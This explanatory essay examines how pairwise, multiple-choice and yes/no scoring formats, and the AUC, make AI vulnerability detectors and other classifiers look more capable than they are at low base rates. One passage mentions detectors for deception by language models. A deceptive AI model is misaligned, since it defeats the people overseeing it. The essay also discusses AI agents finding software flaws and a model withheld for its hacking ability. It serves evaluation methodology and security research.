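# How forced-choice and pairwise scoring formats distort perceived AI capability

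## The scoring formats and what each one asks of a model

A benchmark measures what an AI model can do through a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the results. In some benchmarks the model picks an answer from a list (multiple choice), in others it writes its own answer without seeing any options (free response), and in a few it carries out a whole job with software tools. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. Multiple choice appeared in 40% of them and was the only format in 18.5%. Free response appeared in 46.4%, and fewer than one in ten used a complete real-world task.

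Readers of a score tend to forget the format that produced it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how researchers usually report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, so a model that scores high on mathematics problems gains a reputation for mathematical reasoning. This does little harm when the test resembles the use, but more when a model tested on choosing between two items is used to find one bad item among thousands.

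### One task in five formats

Software security is a convenient example because researchers there have posed much the same problem in very different formats. A program consists of functions, which are named blocks of code that each do one job. Some functions contain a vulnerability, a fault that an attacker can exploit. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) gives an example from a public dataset, a function that divides the size of its input by a number called `num_splits`. The program crashes if another part of it passes in zero for that number. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can find faults like this one.

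The tester could show the model two functions, the faulty one and a repaired version that first checks for zero, and ask which is faulty. This is a forced choice because the model must pick one of the offered answers, and the tester knows that one of them is right. The model's pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks correctly. If the tester draws the faulty and the sound function at random, this share equals the AUC, a common summary of how well a model ranks items (Whitehill, 2015, *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests*). *PatchCon* (2026), which presents a training method for fault detectors, includes a pairwise score that measures whether the detector rates the vulnerable function as more suspicious than its fixed version.

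Showing a model a faulty function alongside its repaired version tells it that one of the two contains a fault, and the differences between them narrow the location almost to the line. The model also doesn't have to decide how suspicious a function must be before flagging it. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) make this last point about ranking, which needs no threshold, in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. Their data also show how little understanding a comparison may require. Repairs mostly add code, so the repaired function was longer in 87.5% of their 1,000 test pairs. A rule that always calls the shorter function faulty would get those pairs right without using the content of the code, but it couldn't judge a single function because it would have no second length to compare.

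Of the 81 papers on machine-learning fault detection that Risse and colleagues surveyed, 88% set the problem as a yes/no question about whether a single function contains a vulnerability. The tester no longer reveals that there is a fault, but still tells the model where to look. The model also lacks information it needs. Whether `num_splits` can ever be zero depends on the code that calls the function, which the model doesn't see. Risse and colleagues checked 300 supposedly vulnerable functions by hand and confirmed 151 of them, but a reader could not have identified any of the 151 from the function alone. Yet a simple classifier that received only word counts, with no code structure, came close to the best published scores on the same datasets, so high scores in this format can evidently come from something other than finding faults.

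In a multiple-choice version, the tester says that the function is faulty and offers four descriptions of the fault: it divides by zero, it writes past the end of a buffer, it never releases its memory, or it uses memory after releasing it. The three wrong descriptions are called distractors. The model now knows that a fault exists and which function contains it, and one of the options describes it correctly. The model can see the division in the code, and it can rule out the last option if nothing there uses released memory. If the tester asks what is wrong with the function without offering the descriptions, the model has to think of division by zero itself.

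In the last format, the model must search an entire codebase with no hint that it contains a fault, as a security team would. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents this way, which are language models that can open files, run commands and choose their own next step. The agents were OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test cases included 50 known memory leaks, where a program reserves memory and fails to release it. Codex found 34 and Claude Code found 40. The researchers then repeated the test, changing only that each agent received a list of the functions that the project uses to reserve and release memory. Codex now found 45 and Claude Code 48, gains of 22 and 16 percentage points. In one case without the list, both agents searched a file of more than 17,000 lines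 and overlooked the project's own memory-reserving function, so they never got as far as reasoning about the leak.

The five formats don't run in order from easy to hard. An agent with the whole codebase has more work to do than a classifier that labels a fixed fragment, but it can look up what calls the function and run the code to check a suspicion, as *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) notes. Agents have also become good at finding bugs. In *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026), a model that simply looked for bugs in eleven web applications found 1,824 that the researchers could reproduce, although it missed about a third of the 221 that a more formal method found.

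### Guessing, and counting the errors

Every format has a chance level, the score expected from random guessing. It is 50% for a pair and 25% for four options. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built four-option tasks whose right answer nobody could work out from the question, and two language models scored between 24.6% and 25.0%. For a written description or a codebase search, the chance level is close to zero because there are so many possible wrong answers. A score of 60% is 10 percentage points above chance on pairs but 35 above chance on four options, and some testers correct for this.

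With yes/no questions, the chance level depends on the mix of cases. In a balanced test set, half the items are faulty, and a coin toss is right half the time. Devign, a popular dataset of functions, is nearly balanced, with 47.9% faulty. In BigVul, another popular dataset, 4.5% are faulty, so a detector that always answers "secure" is right 95.5% of the time, as Risse and colleagues point out.

Plain accuracy is therefore a poor guide, and testers count the two kinds of error separately. Take a balanced set of 200 functions and an imaginary model:

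| | Model flags it | Model clears it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty functions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound functions | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The true-positive rate, which software researchers usually call recall, is the share of faulty functions that the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound functions that it wrongly flags, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged functions that are faulty, here 80 of 90, or 89%.

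Each of the two rates uses a single row of the table, so neither changes if the tester adds more sound functions of the same sort. Precision uses a column, which mixes the two rows, so it depends on the ratio of sound to faulty functions. In a balanced set, the tester chooses that ratio. The base rate, which is the share of faulty functions among all those the model checks in real use, matters more to a user. Nobody knows it exactly, but it is low. For their dataset PrimeVul, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions, so about 3% were faulty (*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*). Because false alarms could far outnumber real finds at such proportions, they suggest holding the false-positive rate under a fixed limit, such as 0.5%, and then measuring how many faults the detector misses.

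Some of these quantities can't be measured in an open-ended search. When Li and colleagues ran the agents on 24 current projects or parts of projects, they could estimate precision by checking the warnings. On the C and C++ projects, about 9% of Codex's warnings were false, against 74% of Claude Code's. But the researchers couldn't compute a true-positive rate, because nobody knew how many faults the projects contained.

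How much the choice of score matters, with the model's answers held fixed, is clear from the experiment by Cichoń and Dmitruk. They showed each model the two functions of a pair separately and asked for a yes/no verdict on each. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded, flagged both functions in 82% of pairs and cleared both in 5%. It got both right in 11% and had them the wrong way round in 2%. Three scores follow from these answers:

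- F1, which combines precision and true-positive rate into one number, comes to 0.67. A detector that flags everything would get the same on a balanced set.
- Credit only for pairs with both verdicts right comes to 11%. A coin toss for each function would earn 25%, since it has to succeed twice.
- Pairwise accuracy, with a coin toss wherever the two verdicts agree, works out at about 55%, against a chance level of 50%.

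The model picked up a little of the difference between the two versions, since it was right far more often than it was reversed. The 0.67 alone could wrongly suggest that it was fairly good at this, and the 11% alone that it was worse than useless. For 37 of the 68 models in the study, the gap between correct and reversed pairs was within the margin of error, so they couldn't be shown to pick up any difference.

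### Choosing an answer and producing one

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple formal statement of the difference between the multiple-choice version of the task and the written description. Let $Q$ be a question and $A_Q$ the set of all its correct answers. A model that receives $Q$ produces a response $R$, and the grader must decide whether $R$ belongs to $A_Q$. This is awkward because $A_Q$ may be very large. For example, "it crashes if `num_splits` is zero" and "division by zero when the caller passes no splits" are both correct, as are many other wordings.

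Multiple choice makes grading trivial by showing the model one correct answer $a$ together with distractors $w_1, \dots, w_n$, and marking the response right only if it is $a$. But the model now sees $a$ and the distractors along with $Q$, so the task changes from generating a member of $A_Q$ to separating $a$ from a few items outside it. A model can do that by recognising the right answer, by eliminating the others, or by noticing that one option looks unlike the rest. Chandak and colleagues show a case from MMLU-Pro, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, in which DeepSeek v3 picked the correct option but answered wrongly when they posed the same question without options. One case shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

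Choosing is a real skill, though. Older analysis tools produce long lists of warnings, most of them false, and engineers already use language models to sort through them, as *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* mentions. A test of telling real faults from apparent ones is about right for that job, and a model that could never have found the faults on its own may still be useful.

### What it means for a score to overstate capability

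Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a phenomenon, the ability people care about. Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence for claims about that phenomenon. In the running example, the phenomenon might be finding faults in real software, the task choosing between two functions, and the metric pairwise accuracy. A model that scores 80% does choose correctly in 80% of such pairs, but it would be a mistake to read the score as "finds 80% of the faults in a codebase", which is a different task with its own score. When we say a format overstates capability, we mean that it encourages this kind of misreading. Chandak and colleagues grant that multiple choice is a reliable measure of "multiple choice test performance".

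Contamination is a different fault, though people often confuse the two. It occurs when test questions, or paraphrases and discussions of them, appear in a model's training data, as *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) explains. The model may then answer from memory, in which case its score overstates its ability even on the tested task. Singh measured the effect by training two copies of each model, giving each the answers to a different half of the tasks, and comparing the copies on the same questions. Having seen the answer raised accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points, and most of the gain remained when the questions were reworded.

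Contamination and format distortion also need different remedies. New questions fix contamination but don't remove the distortion that comes from scoring in pairs, and changing the format doesn't fix bad data. Ding and colleagues report that the code model StarCoder2 reached an F1 of 68% on BigVul and 3% on PrimeVul. Both are yes/no tests on single functions, with similarly small shares of vulnerable ones, so the format can't account for the drop. In BigVul, 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in the test set had exact copies in the training set, and one manual check found that only a quarter of the functions labeled "vulnerable" were.

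Tests that require a model to write its own answer can have the same problems. SWE-bench Verified requires a model to write working changes to real software. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

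## What the AUC measures and what it leaves out

Most detectors give each item a score instead of a verdict. The user picks a threshold, and the detector flags everything that scores at or above it. A lower threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the pairwise accuracy on randomly drawn pairs, even if the detector scores each item separately.

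### From ten scores to a curve

Suppose a detector scores ten functions, five of them faulty. The table lists all ten from most to least suspicious. Each row gives the two rates with the threshold set at that function's score.

| Score | Function | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | faulty | 20% | 0% |
| 0.90 | faulty | 40% | 0% |
| 0.82 | sound | 40% | 20% |
| 0.74 | faulty | 60% | 20% |
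| 0.66 | faulty | 80% | 20% |
| 0.51 | sound | 80% | 40% |
| 0.43 | sound | 80% | 60% |
| 0.35 | faulty | 100% | 60% |
| 0.20 | sound | 100% | 80% |
| 0.08 | sound | 100% | 100% |

The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate (vertical axis) against the false-positive rate (horizontal axis). It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the detector flags nothing. As the threshold drops, each faulty function the detector flags moves the curve up by a fifth, and each sound one moves it right by a fifth. If a detector ranked all five faulty functions above the sound ones, its curve would go straight up and then straight across, and the area under it would be 1. Random guessing gives a curve close to the diagonal, with an area of about 0.5.

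Here the curve takes five steps to the right, one for each sound function, so the area under it consists of five columns, each 0.2 wide. Each column's height is the share of faulty functions that scored higher than that column's sound function. The heights are 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1, so the area is 0.80.

Counting pairs also gives 0.80. Five faulty and five sound functions make 25 pairs. The top two faulty functions outscore all five sound ones, the next two outscore four each, and the last outscores two, so 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 20 of the 25 pairs are correctly ordered. The two results must match because each column counts the faulty functions that outscore one sound function, and adding up the columns counts every correctly ordered pair once.

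In general, let $s_i$ be the scores of $n_1$ faulty functions and $t_j$ the scores of $n_0$ sound ones. If ties count half,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}\sum_{j=1}^{n_0}\left(\mathbb{1}[s_i > t_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_i = t_j]\right),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula contains only comparisons, so the AUC depends on the order of the scores and not on their values, as Whitehill points out.

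The result is old and comes from research on perception. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, credit it to Green and Swets's work on signal detection theory. In their two-alternative forced choice, an observer has to tell which of two stimuli is pure noise and which has a signal in the noise. Green and Swets showed that the probability of a correct answer equals the area under the curve, whatever the shape of the two score distributions. Bamber (1975), in *The area above the ordinal dominance graph*, then linked the area to the Wilcoxon statistic, which also counts pairs, to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another.

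Hanley and McNeil brought this into medicine using one reader's ratings, on a five-point scale, of 109 patients' CT scans, 51 of which were abnormal. The reader rated each scan separately, but counting all 2,958 pairs of one normal and one abnormal scan gives 0.893, exactly the area under the curve drawn from the ratings. The standard error was about 0.03. For the ten functions above, the same formula gives a standard error of about 0.15, so the 0.80 is a poor guide to how the detector would do on other functions.

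The AUC equals pairwise accuracy when each choice follows from two separately assigned scores. A language model that sees both functions at once can also compare them line by line, so its pairwise accuracy may differ from the AUC of the scores it would give functions one at a time.

### What an AUC of 0.90 means at a strict threshold

Suppose the scores of sound functions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and those of faulty functions follow another of the same width but with a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d-prime and written $d'$. Draw one score from each distribution. The difference between them is also normal, with mean $d'$ and variance 1 + 1 = 2, and the detector orders the pair correctly whenever the difference is above zero. So

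$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. An AUC of 0.90 needs $d'/\sqrt{2} = 1.28$, which makes $d'$ about 1.81.

To keep the false-positive rate at 1%, the user has to put the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average sound function. That is 0.51 standard deviations above the average faulty function too, and only about 30% of faulty functions score that high. A false-positive rate of 0.1% puts the threshold at 3.09, and the detector then catches about 10%. The same calculation for other AUCs gives:

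| AUC | d-prime | True-positive rate at 10% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 46% | 13% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 85% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 98% | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 4.37 | 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

A detector that gets 90% of pairs right can miss 70% of the faults when its user allows only one false alarm per hundred sound functions. In a pair, a faulty function only has to outscore one sound function, usually an ordinary one. At a 1% false-positive rate, it has to outscore 99% of sound functions, including nearly all of those that look suspicious.

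The table is based on the assumption that scores follow two normal distributions of equal width. Hanley and McNeil thought that normal distributions fitted data from psychophysics and medical imaging reasonably well, but warned that scores computed from a formula need not follow them. Even if both distributions are normal, unequal widths make a large difference. A detector with an AUC of 0.90 orders 90% of pairs correctly. At a 1% false-positive rate, it catches about 61% of faults if the scores of faulty functions spread twice as widely as those of sound ones, but only about 4% if they spread half as widely.

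### The privacy researchers' case for the left edge of the curve

Data privacy researchers ran into this problem with membership inference attacks, in which someone with access to a trained model tries to work out whether a particular example, such as a patient's record, was in its training data. Testers usually gave the attacker an even mix of members and non-members and reported accuracy or the AUC. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued that these averages measure the wrong thing.

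"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two imaginary attacks. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time on any given user. Their average accuracy is the same, but attack B is practically useless, while attack A completely exposes some people. Attack A's AUC would also be barely above chance, because it orders most pairs at random.

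A real attack showed the opposite pattern. Models usually have a lower loss (roughly, a smaller error) on examples they trained on, so the attack labels an example a member if the model's loss on it is low. Against an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures, it was right 60% of the time on a balanced set of members and non-members. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was always right that they were non-members. Its true-positive rate was no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%, and at 0.1% it found no members at all. Among published attacks, higher accuracy also didn't always mean better results at low false-positive rates. One attack with 59.5% accuracy failed completely at those rates, while another with 53.5% had some success.

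The AUC reflects hardly any of this because it measures area under the whole curve. False-positive rates below 1% occupy a strip of the graph 0.01 wide and 1 high, so whatever the curve does there can change the area by at most 0.01. The right half of the graph, where the detector wrongly flags more than half of the negative cases, always contributes at least as much area as the left half, even though few users would ever operate a detector there.

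Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and drawing the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which give each tenfold step in the false-positive rate the same width. In radiology, McNeil and Hanley (1984) had already discussed the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate as a single index and explained how to calculate its confidence limits. This measure has become the convention in research on membership inference. For example, *LeakBoost* (2026), which presents a new attack, uses it as a main measure and reports the AUC only as a supplement.

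One proposal is to adopt the same standard in AI alignment research, where detectors look for rare behaviour such as deception by a language model. Some of these detectors already have AUCs around 0.99, and at that level the AUC barely separates a good detector from a much better one. In the normal model, an increase in AUC from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives from 58% to 90%.

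The proposal makes sense, but it requires larger test sets. With 1,000 negative cases, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means one false alarm, so a single odd case can change the result a lot. *LeakBoost* also reports a partial AUC, the area under only the left edge of the curve, partly because it is more stable than the curve's height at one point.

### How the mix of test cases moves the AUC

Adding more sound functions of the same sort leaves the expected AUC unchanged, but adding easier ones raises it. Sumpter (2026), in *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure*, built artificial test sets with 1,000 positive cases and 1,000 negative cases that were hard to tell apart. The AUC was 0.68 with 100 easy negatives added, 0.85 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 10,000, although the hard cases stayed just as hard. In the last set, 10 of every 11 negatives are easy, so a positive case usually scores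 higher than a randomly drawn negative.

Much of a codebase consists of short, simple functions in which little can go wrong, and these are easy negatives. A detector could have a high AUC on functions drawn at random from a codebase and still be close to chance at telling a faulty function from its repaired version. Anyone comparing two published AUCs therefore needs to know where the negative cases came from.

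Pooling groups with different base rates has a related effect. Suppose a tester combines 1,000 functions from Devign, where 47.9% are faulty, with 1,000 from BigVul, where 4.5% are. A model that cannot detect faults but can tell the datasets apart, perhaps by coding style, gives every Devign function a score of 0.6 and every BigVul function 0.2. Within each dataset all scores are tied, so the AUC is 0.5. In the pool, 91% of the faulty functions come from Devign, but only 35% of the sound ones do. In a randomly chosen pair of one faulty and one sound function, the faulty one therefore scores higher 59% of the time, the sound one scores higher 3% of the time, and the rest are ties. With ties counting half, the pooled AUC is 0.78.

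The 0.78 is correct for the pool, and such a model might even help a security team decide which of two projects to inspect first. But it doesn't show that the model can find the faulty functions in either project. Computing the AUC separately for each group would test that. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) makes a similar point about classifiers that assign several labels at once. The AUC for a single label doesn't depend on how common that label is, but an AUC pooled over all labels generally does.

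### The dispute over the AUC

Critics of the AUC object both to the number itself and to how people interpret it. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick et al., 2023) focuses mostly on interpretation. It examines predictive tools that government agencies use, including PATTERN, which helps the US Department of Justice sort federal prisoners by their risk of reoffending. PATTERN's developers called it "15% more predictive" than other tools because its AUCs were about 15% higher than the average of the others. A 2020 report called it racially neutral because its AUCs were nearly equal across groups.

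Neither conclusion follows. A higher AUC means the tool orders more pairs correctly, but PATTERN assigns people to risk categories, and the number it misclassifies depends on the thresholds between those categories. Two groups can have the same AUC and very different false-positive rates at the threshold in use. The department later acknowledged that the AUC gives no information about the accuracy of the high-risk category.

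Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also show with ten-case examples that a higher AUC need not mean higher accuracy. One of their models has an AUC of 0.84 and is right in 60% of cases, while another has an AUC of 0.64 and is right in 80%. Part of that gap comes from a badly placed threshold. But in another pair they construct, each model uses its best threshold, and the one with an AUC of 0.88 still has lower accuracy (80%) than the one with an AUC of 0.84 (90%).

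Their other main example concerns calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives events a probability of 80%, about 80% of them happen. If a developer halves all the model's scores, their order and the AUC stay the same, but people who belong in the high-risk category may now fall into the medium one.

Baker, Bosch and colleagues, in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, answer that most of these complaints apply to any single measure. Accuracy doesn't capture calibration either, and it is a poor gold standard, partly because it treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad. They agree that the AUC doesn't measure calibration, that nobody should treat a fixed value such as 0.7 as good enough everywhere, and that a user who cares about one threshold should look at performance there. They suggest the partial AUC for users interested in a range of thresholds. They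 consider the full AUC useful but don't think it should be the only measure.

Baker and colleagues seem right that the AUC is not to blame for the concerns about accuracy, calibration and racial neutrality. It measures ranking, and a developer who needs calibrated probabilities can measure calibration as well. But the equal weight the AUC gives to every false-positive rate is part of the measure itself. A reader can't tell from an AUC of 0.90 whether the detector catches 4% or 61% of faults at a strict threshold.

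When two ROC curves cross, the detector with the larger AUC may be the worse one over nearly the whole range of thresholds that matters (Hand 2009, *Measuring classifier performance*). Crossings are common. In one comparison Hand cites, a single classifier was best across the whole curve on only one of ten datasets.

Hand's main objection is to how the AUC weights the costs of different errors. Suppose a missed fault costs $c$ and a false alarm costs $1-c$. For each value of $c$, some threshold gives the lowest total cost. A tester who doesn't know a future user's costs can average these lowest costs over many values of $c$, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Hand proves that the AUC corresponds to such an average, but with weights that come from the detector's own scores. The AUC may therefore give most weight to costly misses for one detector and to costly false alarms for another.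 Yet the relative cost of the two errors depends on the problem, for instance on what a crash costs and how long an engineer takes to check a warning. Hand compares using the AUC to measuring two people with rulers whose units depend on their heights, and proposes the H measure, which by default applies the same cost weights to every detector.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the ranking interpretation escapes the objection. The probability of ordering a random pair correctly involves no costs, and it means the same thing for every detector. They also trace Hand's result to the assumption that users always choose the best threshold, which they find too optimistic, since a threshold that was best on the test data may not be best later. They instead set the threshold at the score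 of a randomly drawn item and treat all values of $c$ as equally likely. On a balanced test set, the expected loss, on the same scale as an error rate, is then

$$\frac{1-\text{AUC}}{2} + \frac{1}{4}.$$

This expected loss falls steadily as the AUC rises, and the cost weights no longer depend on the detector. But even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 25%, because a random threshold is often a bad one. The reply makes the AUC consistent as an average over thresholds and costs, but it is less useful to someone who knows roughly which error is worse and would never pick a threshold at random.

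The best argument for the AUC is that it allows comparisons across datasets. Chance is always 0.5, and the share of positive cases has little effect on the result. Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, simulated 156 data scenarios with different base rates and applied 18 measures to five machine-learning models and a random guesser. The AUC varied least, both in its values for individual models and in the resulting rankings. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues object that AUC estimates become noisier when one class is rare. Baker and colleagues accept this but point out that testers can calculate the size of the error with a formula and report it.

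Li treats the AUC's consistency across base rates as a virtue. This consistency is useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a model ranks cases better than its predecessor did. But a person who has to act on the flags also needs to know their precision, which depends on the base rate, and the AUC leaves that out.

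## What happens to a good score when the target is rare

Suppose a detector checks $N$ functions, of which a share $p$ are faulty. It flags a share $t$ of the faulty functions (its true-positive rate) and a share $f$ of the sound ones (its false-positive rate). That makes $Npt$ correct flags and $N(1-p)f$ false alarms. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags, and $N$ cancels out:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

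The ratio of correct flags to false alarms is easier to work with:

$$\frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f}.$$

If one function in 100 is faulty, $p/(1-p)$ is 1/99. For half of its flags to be right, the detector must be 99 times as likely to flag a faulty function as a sound one.

With its threshold halfway between the average scores of the two groups, the detector with an AUC of 0.90 and normally distributed scores misses about 18% of faulty functions and wrongly flags about 18% of sound ones. On a balanced set, 82% of its flags are right. If only 100 of 10,000 functions are faulty, it flags 82 of them but also about 1,800 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only about 4% of its flags are right. The table gives its precision at three thresholds and four base rates.

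| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision if 1 in 2 is faulty | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 18% | 82% | 33% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 1% | 97% | 77% | 23% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 99% | 92% | 50% | 9% |

When one case in 1,000 has a fault, even the strictest threshold in the table misses 90% of the faults, and nine out of ten of its flags are false alarms.

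The calculated precision is only as accurate as the two rates used to compute it. If the false-positive rate was measured on repaired versions of faulty functions, which are hard to tell from the faulty originals, the rate on ordinary code may be much lower and precision higher. The rates can also be worse outside the test, for instance when real code looks different from the test code.

### The face-classification study

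Wang and Kosinski (2018), in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, trained a classifier on photos from a US dating website, whose users had identified themselves as gay or straight. Given five photos each of two men, one gay and one straight, the classifier told them apart 91% of the time, compared with 83% for pairs of women. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

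The news site Inverse reported that with five photos the system "would get male orientation correct 91 percent of the time", as if the researchers had tested it on one man at a time. The Economist correctly explained in *Advances in AI are used to spot signs of sexuality* that the 91% applies only when the system compares two men, one of whom is known to be gay, and that accuracy outside the lab would be much lower.

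How much lower depends on the base rate, and the researchers worked through an example with a realistic one. Kosinski and Wang, in *Author Note*, a commentary last updated in 2022, imagine 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, whom a classifier with an AUC of 0.91 ranks by how likely they are to be gay:

| Men ranked highest | Gay men among them | Precision | Share of the 70 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 13% |
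| 30 | 23 | 77% | 33% |
| 100 | 47 | 47% | 67% |

A random sample of 100 men would include seven gay men on average. The normal model gives almost the same results for this AUC, about 9, 22 and 44.

So the 91% doesn't mean that nine in ten of the classifier's verdicts are right. The classifier could still do harm despite the 47% figure, because someone who wanted to expose gay men could start at the top of the list, where nine of the top ten men are gay. Kosinski and Wang meant the study as a warning about privacy.

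The 91% is a share of pairs, so it can't be compared with the share of men labeled correctly. Some critics made that comparison when they objected that calling every man straight would be right 93% of the time. Kosinski and Wang concede the point and answer, correctly, that accuracy is a poor measure when one group is rare, but they didn't need to concede it. In their own example of 1,000 men, labeling the top 30 gay and everyone else straight produces 7 false alarms and 47 misses. That gives an accuracy of 94.6%, which is higher than the 93% from calling every man straight.

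The example with 1,000 men changes only the mix of gay and straight men. The classifier's error rates still come from a sample of white Americans with dating profiles, and critics questioned those rates too. The essay *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* points out that some differences between the average faces are superficial, such as the eyeshadow the average straight woman appears to be wearing. Kosinski and Wang themselves report differences in makeup and baseball caps. They reply that the classifier did about as well on Facebook profile pictures, that human judges found the dating photos no more revealing than lab photos, and that two later studies with new data replicated the result.

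The Facebook test is good evidence that the cues aren't peculiar to one website. It doesn't show whether they come from the face or from grooming, because people choose their profile pictures on both sites. The distinction hardly matters for privacy on social media, since a cue from makeup exposes someone just as well. It would matter for a street camera, because people don't pose for its pictures and both error rates could be quite different.

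### Handing a model the flaw, or making it search

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it had kept from general release because of the model's hacking ability. It also publicized some of the software flaws the model had found. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested whether much smaller models could find the same flaws. Fort runs AISLE, a company that sells AI flaw detection, so he has an interest in the answer. He cut out the one function that contained a publicized flaw, explained what the function was for, and asked eight models to assess it. All eight found the flaw.

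After a reader noticed that one of these models also reported a flaw in the repaired function, Fort tested six models three times on each version. They flagged the faulty version in all 18 runs and the repaired one in 12 of 18. Only one model was right every time. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw, rather than finding it in a haystack.

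Precision in this small balanced test is 18 out of 30, or 60%. It would be unfair to put the 67% false-positive rate into the formula for a whole codebase, because it comes from one function, and a repaired function is an unusually hard negative. Fort acknowledges that a full scan would go worse than his test, because he gave the models the right function and often a hint. He still recommends running cheap models over everything, arguing that coverage makes up for lower intelligence. Nearly all the functions in such a scan are sound, so the false-positive rate, where his models did badly, largely determines how much work the scan creates. Fort says the surrounding system has to filter out the false alarms, which may well be possible, but his experiment didn't test it.

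Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues (2026), in *Antaeus*, tested a full search on 35 real code repositories, each with a known logic flaw, such as a missing permission check or a leak of private information. They gave the tools no hint about where the flaw was. One method showed Claude Opus 4.7 a single function at a time. Another let an agent explore the repository freely. The researchers' own system, Antaeus, first ranks functions by their relevance to security, then gives the model information about the surrounding code, and finally discards warnings that recur across many similar pieces of code.

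| Method | Flaws found in at least one of three runs | Flaws found per run | False alarms per run | False alarms per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, one function at a time | 9 | 7.3 | 2,009 | 274 |
| Opus 4.7 agent | 5 | 2.3 | 410 | 176 |
| Opus 4.8 agent | 7 | 4.0 | 240 | 60 |
| Antaeus with Opus 4.7 | 20 | 17.3 | 1,732 | 100 |

Armillotta and colleagues put the yield of Antaeus at one flaw per 87 findings. To get this figure, they compare the flaws found in any of three runs with the false alarms from an average run. Using an average run for both, as in the last column, gives one flaw per 100 false alarms. The true yield could be better than either figure, because the researchers counted every finding except the known flaw as a false alarm, and some of those findings may be real, undocumented flaws.

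The ranking step in Antaeus cut 186,859 functions to 6,112 without losing any of the 35 flawed ones, which raised the base rate from about 0.02% to 0.6%. In an average run, Antaeus then flagged about half of the remaining functions that were flawed and 28% of those that were not. These rates would give a precision of about 63% on a balanced set, but they give only 1% at a base rate of 0.6%.

Searching for something rare doesn't always produce mostly false alarms, though. Li and colleagues found that Codex gave only 22 warnings in about nine million lines of C and C++ code, and 2 of them were false. With so few warnings in so much code, its false-positive rate must be tiny, but its true-positive rate on these projects is unknown. CodeQL, a traditional analysis tool, produced 6,345 warnings on just one of the projects, and about three quarters of a sample were false. Codex did worse on Java,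 where 32% of its warnings were false. The researchers also used Codex to judge the warnings, including its own, although their manual check of 621 verdicts found 94% correct.

### What the public evidence on Mythos includes

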